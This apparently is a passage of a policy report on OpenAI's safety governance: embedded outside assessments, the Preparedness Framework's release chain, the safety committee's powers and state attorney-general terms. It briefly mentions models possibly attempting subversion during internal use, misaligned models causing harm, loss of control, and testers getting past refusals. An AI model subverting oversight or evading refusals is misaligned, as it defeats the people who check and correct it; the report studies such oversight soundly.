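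Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest public account of the rules. Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read their raw chains of thought. They can also see selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and pays for the computing power, but Transluce accepts no payment for its work. During the pilot, Transluce may ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

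Transluce controls the content of its public report, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about unreleased models. If OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, Transluce may say so publicly.

Apollo's terms are similar. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz quotes a further rule that Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

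This rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee can be wrong or speak loosely, and OpenAI doesn't want gossip in an official report. But it gives the company a good deal of control over the evidence that is hardest to get elsewhere. A researcher may know that a team skipped a test even though no document records it. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could say that the company had declined to confirm something, but readers would have to guess what it was.

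If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at the company and can then escalate to OpenAI's executives and the committee. If that doesn't work, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. This is an important change because company leadership briefs the committee, and on this subject at least, members will get evidence that executives have not filtered. Transluce has not said whether the committee can order OpenAI to grant access or can only advise it.

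### Does the pilot keep Altman's promise?

It does not, at least so far. Transluce, a participant, wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access", and it has little reason to understate that access.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also said none of them could read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

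Von Arx objects to this because employees help evaluators notice what they would otherwise miss. An assessor who chooses what to look for from a list of approved documents will probably miss whatever the list leaves out. An employee who wants to report something embarrassing also has to accept that the company will learn about the conversation, which presumably deters many people.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He has an obvious grievance, but he was also the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knows better than most what such evaluators need.

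OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. There are good reasons to be careful about access, since full access would let outsiders see trade secrets and security weaknesses, and every extra account gives hackers another way in. However, those reasons applied equally when Altman made the promise in September.

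The argument for the pilot is that it goes well beyond what outside testers had before. METR can set its own priorities within an enormous training run, and Transluce can read the reasoning of an unreleased model. Mowshowitz thought the partners credible and the investigations valuable, and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. But he also concluded that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented it as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company was backing away from it. Transluce gives some reason to hope otherwise, saying that it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and deeper access, although they have not settled the details.

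Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the arrangement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended to give, and said he was disappointed at an attempt to influence a decision while talks continued. Faisal (2026) reported both statements in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

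Chen's reply depends on the word "initial", and OpenAI's announcement does divide Apollo's work into two stages. But for the first stage alone, OpenAI promised access to selected "public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", as well as monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. That is hard to reconcile with a scope limited to part of one model's training. The narrower scope would also make most of Apollo's task impossible, because examining how one model was trained can't show whether models have attempted subversion during internal use. In a memo, Nightingale likewise judged the access insufficient to assess the claims Apollo was meant to test.

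The talks were still going on in early December, so OpenAI may yet widen the scope. This looks like the sort of disagreement the committee is there to settle, but neither Faisal nor EconoTimes mentions its members being involved. The outcome also matters for regulation. According to Faisal, OpenAI has argued against government-led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that companies can invite in organisations like Apollo instead. That argument is much weaker if the company decides how much those organisations can see.

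### The reorganisation of safety teams

The fifth recommendation was to bring safety work together. OpenAI said in September 2024 that it had reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to "ensure tighter connections across the company". It didn't say which teams it had moved or how anyone would know whether the connections had improved.

The next month OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for highly capable AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, left, and OpenAI moved the other members to different teams. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. The team was the second with a long-term safety role that OpenAI had broken up in five months, after Superalignment. Moving specialists to other teams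 can help make safety part of everyday work, but it also leaves fewer people whose main job is long-term questions.

A larger dispute followed in August 2026 over the Preparedness team, which had tested GPT-4o and assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, only weeks after the Hugging Face attack. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), which summarised the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

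OpenAI denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told the publication the next day, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin acknowledged in the article that its publisher should have asked OpenAI for comment before running the story.

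Both sides agree that different senior people now handle different kinds of catastrophic risk, but they disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists. Constantin argued that no single team now had an overview of all the risks, while OpenAI's reply implies that Jain has one. One manager can combine the work of several specialists, and people who know biology or hacking well will probably run better tests in their own field.

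The danger of dividing safety work by subject is that risks spanning several subjects may be missed. A model that can both improve AI systems and break into computers is more worrying than either ability alone would suggest, and somebody has to be responsible for noticing this. A dedicated team makes that responsibility clear. A head of safety can take it on too, but she also has the company's other safety work to run. It is hard to see how OpenAI's new arrangement, which divides the work by subject, serves a recommendation to unify it.

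The second version of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, is the closest OpenAI has come to the single framework it promised. It covers only severe risks, so it leaves out much of what OpenAI checks before a launch, including the mental health and teenage safety tests reported in its system cards.

### The record so far

| Recommendation | Later action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Make the committee independent | OpenAI removed its employees from the committee and gave it authority to delay releases in September 2024 | Done |
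| Tighten segmentation and add round-the-clock security staff | The Financial Times reported tighter internal limits and more security staff in July 2025, but this does not establish full night cover | Partly done |
| Evaluate a centre for sharing threat information | Frontier Model Forum members agreed to share such information in March 2025, without a dedicated centre | Partly done |
| Look for more ways to explain safety work | OpenAI published regular system cards and new kinds of tests, with gaps such as GPT-4.1 | Done |
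| Explore more independent testing | Outside groups tested o1, o3 and GPT-5.6, and four organisations joined the pilot in November 2026. Altman's later promise of employee-like access remains unmet | Done |
| Lead the push for industry-wide standards | OpenAI published guidance for evaluators in 2026, but said that embedded evaluations still had no standards | Partly done |
| Build one safety and security framework | OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, for severe risks only | Partly done |
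| Connect safety teams more closely | OpenAI closed AGI Readiness in October 2024 and had divided catastrophic-risk work by subject by August 2026 | Not shown |

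## Who decides whether an OpenAI model is released?

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model. This has been the rule since the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and it remains the rule in the second (*Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Staff test the model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee and the board can intervene. But OpenAI's published rules don't require the committee or the board to approve a model before its release.

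### The High and Critical thresholds

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm and sets two danger levels for each. A model at the High level significantly increases a risk that already exists. A model at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a threat with no ready precedent.

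| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
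| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For self-improvement, the specific guidelines at this level cover only tighter security. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards should be when it wrote the framework, and its guideline for all three capabilities was to "halt further development" until it had.

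### Tests and safeguards

The process covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also covers agents that substantially advance what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them, and updates that make a model unexpectedly more capable. When it is unclear whether the process applies, SAG decides.

Staff start with automated tests. For each test, they set a score in advance that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available, since a determined attacker would try to do the same. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in a Capabilities Report. SAG considers how reliable the tests are and does not treat the scores as automatically decisive. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or testing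 by outside experts.

If a model has crossed a threshold, SAG needs a second document, the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that would remain. The report must cover both malicious users and the possibility that the model is misaligned and causes harm on its own. SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest stronger ones or a different kind of release. OpenAI wants SAG's demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still addressing the risk.

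A lot depends on what "sufficiently minimize" means. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements on this point, and the framework gives many examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but it doesn't set a level of confidence that SAG has to reach. A critical essay, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out this gap and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That is a little harsh, because OpenAI did commit to running the tests and writing the reports. Still, two careful people could read the same Safeguards Report and disagree about whether the safeguards are good enough, so it matters who makes the final decision.

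OpenAI may also reduce what it requires of its own models for a capability if another developer releases a model rated High or Critical in that capability without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The framework names no separate decision-maker for this, so the choice presumably falls to the chief executive too.

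### The decision

SAG is not independent of the person it advises. OpenAI leadership appoints its chair and members, who serve one-year terms that leadership can renew. The chair makes SAG's final decisions, so the chair alone can settle a disagreement among the members.

SAG's recommendation then goes to OpenAI leadership, here meaning the chief executive or a designated person. That person makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Leadership can also act without SAG, which does not have the ability to "filibuster". This is sensible in an emergency, when OpenAI should not have to wait for a divided group before it withdraws a model, but the rule isn't limited to emergencies or to decisions that make a model safer.

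Under the 2025 framework, the whole chain works like this:

| Step | Who proposes | Who decides | Who is only informed | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Staff, in the Capabilities Report | SAG | Employees who ask for a summary | The release should wait, because the tests are compulsory |
| Safeguards | Staff, in the Safeguards Report | SAG | Unspecified | A High model should wait, because safeguards are compulsory |
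| Recommendation | SAG's members | SAG's chair | Employees who ask for a summary | The chief executive can decide without it |
| Release | SAG | The chief executive or a designated person | The committee | No release |
| Oversight | The committee, which can request reports and review decisions | Nobody, since a review does not itself change a decision | Unspecified | The decision stands |
| Reversal | Unspecified | The full board | OpenAI leadership, which must then comply | The decision stands |

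### Can the committee stop a release on its own?

OpenAI's own texts give different answers, and the differences come down to a few words.

OpenAI wrote the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), before the Safety and Security Committee existed. Under that version, the board had all the oversight powers. It could review decisions, demand reports, reverse decisions and order a different course. It would also receive the relevant documents "without needing to proactively ask", along with a monthly report from the Preparedness team.

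In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would "along with the full board, exercise oversight over model launches", including "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". "Along with" could mean that the committee and the board each have this authority, or that they must use it together. The first reading is more natural, because the committee is the subject of the sentence and OpenAI was presenting the committee's new independence as an improvement. But OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how the committee would vote on a delay or who would judge whether its concerns had been addressed.

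Appendix B of the April 2025 framework, which covers decision-making, reuses the 2023 wording almost exactly. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that the board could review decisions and require reports, and in the next sentence that the board could reverse a decision. In 2025 it replaced the board with the committee in the first sentence but not the second. On a plain reading, the committee can review a decision but only the full board can reverse it. This was probably deliberate, since OpenAI edited one sentence and kept the next. The appendix does not mention the power to delay.

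OpenAI has not publicly withdrawn that power, so the two texts are best read together. The committee can probably delay a release on its own, but only the full board can overturn the chief executive's decision. A long enough delay would have much the same effect as a reversal, though the board could presumably end a delay it disagreed with because the committee is part of the board. The unpublished board resolution on the committee's authority may settle this.

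OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware gave the committee a firmer basis for acting alone, because they gave it the power to halt releases. OpenAI has not published a version of Appendix B that includes this power.

The 2025 text also guarantees less information than the 2023 one. It drops the monthly report and the promise to send the board documents without a request. Instead, OpenAI will give the committee "visibility into processes", and the committee can require more. The September 2024 announcement partly makes up for this by promising briefings before major releases and regular reports on technical assessments. But the old board's main complaint was that executives had kept it badly informed, so it is strange that OpenAI removed the framework's clearest guarantee of information. OpenAI also dropped a line saying that leadership would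 consult the board when appointing SAG's members.

### An invented example

Suppose OpenAI has built a model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected computer networks, which puts it at High for cybersecurity. OpenAI first released a model it treated as High in this area in February 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In this example, the company plans to train the model to refuse harmful requests and to monitor its use. Half of SAG's members think these safeguards are enough. The other half point out that testers can still get past the refusals fairly often, and they doubt that the monitoring would catch a skilled attacker in time. The launch is two weeks away, and the chief executive wants to go ahead.

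**Under the December 2023 framework**, staff would repeat the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI could release it only if the score fell to "medium" or lower. The sceptics could point to this fixed rule, but they would still have to convince people that the score was too high. SAG's chair would send the case to the chief executive, with a copy to the board. The chief executive would decide whether the model had met the rule, and the board could reverse that decision.

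**Under the September 2024 announcement**, the 2023 framework still applied, but the committee was now involved too. Executives would brief its members on the safety tests, and the members could delay the launch until someone dealt with the refusal problem. They might learn that SAG was split if the briefing was candid, or through their regular contact with the safety teams.

**Under the April 2025 framework**, the "medium" rule no longer exists, and SAG's chair would have to take a side. If the chair sided with the sceptics, SAG might recommend releasing the model only to trusted customers, but the chief executive could reject this and accept the remaining risk. The committee could ask for SAG's reasoning and review the decision, but it would have to persuade the full board quickly to get the decision reversed under Appendix B. If the chair sided with the other half, SAG would recommend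 release, and the committee might have no obvious reason to look further.

In none of these cases could SAG's sceptics stop the model themselves. The chief executive could stop it in all three.

The loss of the "medium" rule matters most to the sceptics, but OpenAI had a decent reason for dropping it. In the 2025 framework, it called its old approach of repeating capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". Those tests measure what a model will do when asked, so they are a poor measure of safeguards such as monitoring accounts and banning attackers. Judging each safeguard separately is probably better science, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a score with a ceiling, and it leaves more to the judgement of whoever decides.

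OpenAI loosened its commitment to outside checks at the same time. In 2023 it wrote that independent third parties would audit its test results. In 2025 it promised outside evaluation only if it decided that a release warranted deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

### A veto and an approval

The committee's power to delay a release is a kind of veto. OpenAI can release a model unless the committee acts, whereas if the committee's approval were required, OpenAI would have to wait for it.

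In the example, a committee with a veto has two weeks to find out about the split in SAG, meet, agree that the problem is serious and intervene. If its members are busy or unsure, the model is released. If release required the committee's approval, the committee could ask why testers were getting past the refusals and wait for a good answer. The executives would then have to worry about the deadline, which would give them a strong reason to bring the evidence early.

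OpenAI's 2023 framework shows how the board's veto is meant to work, using the example of an imaginary model that reaches "high" for persuasion. SAG and leadership agree on a plan, and the board "does not overrule the decision", so the process continues without the board having to act.

Requiring the committee's approval would also cause problems, because OpenAI releases models and updates often and the committee's members have other jobs. They might delay harmless updates or routinely approve whatever executives sent them. Even an unused veto can have an effect if executives fix problems because they expect the committee to object. But this works only if the committee is likely to learn of the problems, and the 2025 framework does little to ensure that.

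### Who approves the rules?

In September 2024, OpenAI promised the committee one compulsory approval, which covered the rules and not individual models. It said the single framework it planned, including the launch criteria, would be "approved by the Safety and Security Committee".

The April 2025 framework does not mention any such approval, even in its list of changes. As with releases, SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. The committee may have approved the 2025 version in private, but the framework does not require the committee's approval for the next version.

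In May 2026 OpenAI published a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It explains how the company meets the rules for the most capable models in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

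The new document applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold of thousands of deaths. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The 2025 framework does not track either as a separate category. OpenAI sorts most of these risks into three tiers, and the top tier for cyberattacks matches the framework's Critical threshold almost word for word.

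The document is vaguer about who decides. OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and it will record why it considers the risk acceptable, drawing on SAG's recommendations. The document refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI governs releases. The chief executive therefore still makes the decision.

SAG, the general counsel and other executives are among those who can propose changes to the document. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and determines which updates are necessary. Material updates "will be presented to" the committee "for oversight", and OpenAI will publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. The "Update and approval process" section does not specify who approves an update.

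"Presented to" is much weaker than "approved by", because the committee can object to a change but its agreement isn't required. Its approval isn't required for the Preparedness Framework either, which contains the main launch criteria. OpenAI could fairly reply that the 2024 promise was about launch criteria, and that lawyers should lead on this document because it is mostly about complying with the law. But that wouldn't explain why the framework doesn't need the committee's approval.

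The Frontier Governance Framework also names the companies that are legally responsible. OpenAI OpCo LLC must comply with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the models in the EU, must comply with the European code. The Irish company's board of directors oversees the risks "for EU purposes". Material updates go to that board as well as to the committee. The committee is therefore not the only overseer, and OpenAI has not explained what would happen if the Irish directors objected to a model that the chief executive had approved.

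### Is there a newer Preparedness Framework?

The April 2025 version is the latest publicly known as of early December 2026. OpenAI committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, but a review need not lead to changes, so the age of the text does not show that OpenAI missed a review.

OpenAI plans to replace its current framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company said it needed a broader approach and would develop one that covers training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any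 frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company was also working on a framework for this.

OpenAI's rewrite of the framework is late by the company's own standard. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. It had not published a new version of the framework by then.

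The instruction to halt development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for Critical models was firmer than an expectation. OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra, described much stronger security and monitoring, and concluded that the safeguards were sufficient under the existing framework. These descriptions may count as the missing specification. It would be more convincing if OpenAI had set a general standard first and then measured Astra against it, because a company that writes the standard while preparing a launch can fit it to the model it wants to release. None of the three posts about Astra identifies who judged the safeguards sufficient. When OpenAI announced the rewrite, it did not mention whether the committee would have to approve the new framework.

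## What did the attorneys general of California and Delaware require?

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware got OpenAI to agree to written terms about the Safety and Security Committee. The committee stays with the nonprofit and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair can't join the company's board but can attend that board's meetings, and directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security matters. These terms bind OpenAI much more tightly than its 2024 announcement did, but enforcement depends almost entirely on the two attorneys general's offices.

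### Why two states had a say

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors when they neglect its purpose, so US states give that job to their attorneys general. OpenAI's nonprofit answers to two of them. It is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that do business or hold assets in his state, even if they incorporated elsewhere. Either official could have gone to court to try to stop a restructuring, so in practice OpenAI needed both not to object.

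Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI wanted to convert to a for-profit. That December, OpenAI proposed having a public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have lost oversight of the business, leaving a safety committee of its board with little to do. Jennings and Bonta pressed for changes, and OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta answering a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

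In September 2025 the two attorneys general warned OpenAI's board about safety, after the widely reported deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT. They wrote that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). This argument gave them leverage over model launches. Neither regulates AI models as such, but both supervise charities, so they can ask about safety if it is part of the charity's purpose.

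OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October. It turned its for-profit limited liability company into OpenAI Group PBC, in which the nonprofit received a stake of about 26% and Class N shares. These shares carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the mission previously came before profit in everything the business did, but now does so only on safety and security. The nonprofit therefore exercises much of its remaining control over the business through the committee.

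### The terms on safety

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, is the fullest public text of the requirements. Delaware Attorney General Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, with closely matching terms on safety.

The most important term lets the committee halt a release. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, if necessary by "halting the release of models or AI systems", and it can do so even when a model is within the risk thresholds for release. It could therefore stop a model that stays below every threshold in the Preparedness Framework but still worries the committee, for example because the model manipulates people.

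According to the memorandum, the committee "has and will continue to have" this authority, so on paper the states confirmed an existing power. That power is still broader than the power to delay that OpenAI announced in 2024, because the committee can now also demand particular safeguards.

It is less clear whether the committee can stop training or internal testing, which is where the Hugging Face attack began. The strongest measure that the states and OpenAI listed is halting a release. A different term may give it that power, because the company and the nonprofit must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and the committee's oversight covers model development as well as deployment.

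It is also unclear whether the approval right is stronger than the veto in OpenAI's published rules, as the word "approval" suggests. The right has to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and "effective" may only mean that a power to halt releases amounts to approval. Bonta should know which reading is right because OpenAI must give his office the contract, but the public cannot check because OpenAI has not published it.

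The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and not of the company. As chair, Zico Kolter has "full observation rights" at meetings of the company's board and its committees. He also receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. This partly addresses the old board's complaint that executives withheld information from it. But if executives don't tell the directors about a failed test, this term gives Kolter no separate right to hear about it.

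The company's charter includes the mission-first rule, which says that on safety and security, directors must "consider only the Mission" and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This departs sharply from the rule for an ordinary public benefit corporation, whose directors have to balance its mission against shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain called the mission-first rule a critical foundational requirement.

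The rule has two problems. First, the memorandum counts everything the committee decides as a safety and security issue but doesn't otherwise define the term. The budget for safety research, which was at the centre of the Superalignment dispute, could be a safety issue or an ordinary spending decision. Second, the rule applies to directors, but under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive decides on releases. Altman is also a director, but he doesn't approve launches in that role. The board could overrule him, and would have to follow the rule when it did, but it may never consider the launch.

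### What the states can do about a breach

The two offices are supposed to learn about problems through regular contact. Senior people from OpenAI must be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations. Oddly, the memorandum doesn't require any meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, whose members would know most about whether the safety terms are working.

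If Bonta thinks OpenAI has broken the agreement, he can take the company to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines for a breach, so the court would have to work out a remedy. Bonta's decision not to object was also conditional on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. If it left out something material, he could presumably challenge the restructuring itself. But investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026, and a judge seems unlikely to unwind a deal of that size, so the threat is probably more useful in negotiations than in court.

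Both states can also use charity law to act against nonprofit directors who breach their duties. The Not For Private Gain coalition believes this would cover a committee that allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Such a breach would be hard to prove, since the members could say they had honestly judged the model safe. The coalition therefore wanted the states to require that each important decision be recorded in writing when it was made. The California memorandum has no such requirement.

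OpenAI has to do different things depending on which part of the arrangement it wants to change:

| Change | What the California memorandum requires |
|---|---|
| The committee's authority | Advance notice of material changes, with no minimum period |
| The contract on the committee's approval right | A prompt copy of any material amendment |
| The mission in the company's charter | The nonprofit's written approval and 21 days' notice |
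| The nonprofit's sole right to appoint company directors | The nonprofit's written approval and 21 days' notice |
| Ending the memorandum | The written consent of both California and OpenAI |

Only the last of these gives the state a veto. For changes that need 21 days' notice, the notice period doesn't start until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, and Bonta can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. Neither protection applies when the committee's authority changes, which is strange given how much of the agreement depends on the committee. Delaware must also receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

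OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the notice requirement lets the company reduce the committee's powers as long as it warns the state. Bonta could reply that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so taking it away would be a breach. His argument looks stronger on that power but weaker on the others, which the memorandum describes mainly by reference to the unpublished board resolution of 15 September 2024.

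### Who else can enforce the terms?

Hardly anyone other than the attorneys general can enforce these commitments. The memorandum applies only to California and OpenAI, so a user, an employee or a company that an OpenAI model had hacked probably couldn't sue over a breach of it. The nonprofit could enforce its own contract with the company, but its directors would have to act against a company that most of them also help to run. Shareholders have some legal rights over how a public benefit corporation treats its mission, but few would sue to make their own company earn less.

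Renny Hwang signed the agreement for the nonprofit as deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, part of the business that the nonprofit is meant to control. This doesn't make the agreement less binding, but it is consistent with the nonprofit's wider reliance on the company's staff.

### The case against the terms

Critics mainly object that the states let the same people sit on both boards. The only limit is that at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, must stay off the company's board. This weakens the nonprofit's power to remove company directors, because nine of its eleven directors would be voting on themselves or on colleagues from the other board. To address divided loyalties, the states required annual training on directors' duties to each board. A company executive, the chief compliance officer, provides the training along with outside lawyers.

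Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was illusory because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". This was too strong even then, because the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman in 2023, though the dismissal lasted only four days, which gives his point some support. Kolter has since testified that the committee formally requested delays to models, which makes Weissman's claim harder to defend now.

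The nonprofit may also have a financial incentive to favor speed. Besides its 26% stake, it holds a warrant that gives it an undisclosed number of additional shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worried that this incentive could bias the committee's decisions about releases. As far as is known, members don't personally gain from the warrant, so their incentive is probably weaker than an investor's. Still, anyone who cares about the nonprofit's charitable work has a reason to want the company to grow quickly.

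Investors also gained a limited power to remove the company's directors. Removal takes a two-thirds shareholder vote, and shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the nonprofit held 26% of the shares, the others would have needed about 90% of the remaining votes to remove a director against its wishes. They also can't remove anyone from the nonprofit's board, so a committee member who lost a seat on the company's board could stay on the committee.

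The nonprofit already has the power to fix some of the problems critics describe. If the company and the nonprofit disagree about which staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides, and the company must supply them for free. The board can therefore insist on staff for the committee. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this term in September 2026 because it found no sign of dedicated oversight staff, but the board may not have asked for any.

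The coalition's audit also shows how little outsiders can check. The coalition reviewed 20 commitments and could confirm that OpenAI was complying with five. It presumed compliance with eight others because nothing suggested otherwise. It found no definite breach but rated three commitments as potentially broken, including the mission-first rule. OpenAI must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and as of early September it had not published the first. Even a punctual report might not help outsiders much, because OpenAI doesn't have to include anything about the committee's decisions.

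In a 2026 statement published by the Economic Security Project, another coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, asked Bonta to revisit the agreement before the company sells shares to the public and to consider whether the nonprofit's governance protects against conflicts of interest. The coalition also wrote to his office about shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that does business with OpenAI, and named Altman and Adam D'Angelo, who sits on the committee, among the shareholders. ArcaMax reported that the group called this "evidence of self-dealing" under California law. The accusation concerns a purchase, not a model launch, but D'Angelo's stake would be another financial tie between a committee member and OpenAI's business. Bonta is not publicly known to have changed the agreement in response to either request.

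### The case for the terms

Before October 2025, the committee's power to delay releases depended on a resolution that OpenAI's board could change and an announcement on the company's website. No outsider had a clear right to object if OpenAI removed that power. OpenAI has now promised a state government, in a signed agreement, that the committee can halt releases. The agreement has no expiry date, and OpenAI can't end it on its own.

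Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, acknowledged that OpenAI cannot ignore or dilute the terms without risking legal action. It added that the states might oversee OpenAI more actively than before, because regular meetings and reports had replaced a general power they could choose not to use. Robert Bartlett, a law and business professor at Stanford, said the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

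These arguments are convincing about the committee's legal position. OpenAI would now find it much harder to abolish the committee quietly or to claim that it was only ever advisory. But although the states secured the committee's right to act, they did little to ensure that it would, and it could satisfy almost every term without ever halting anything.

### What the two offices have done since

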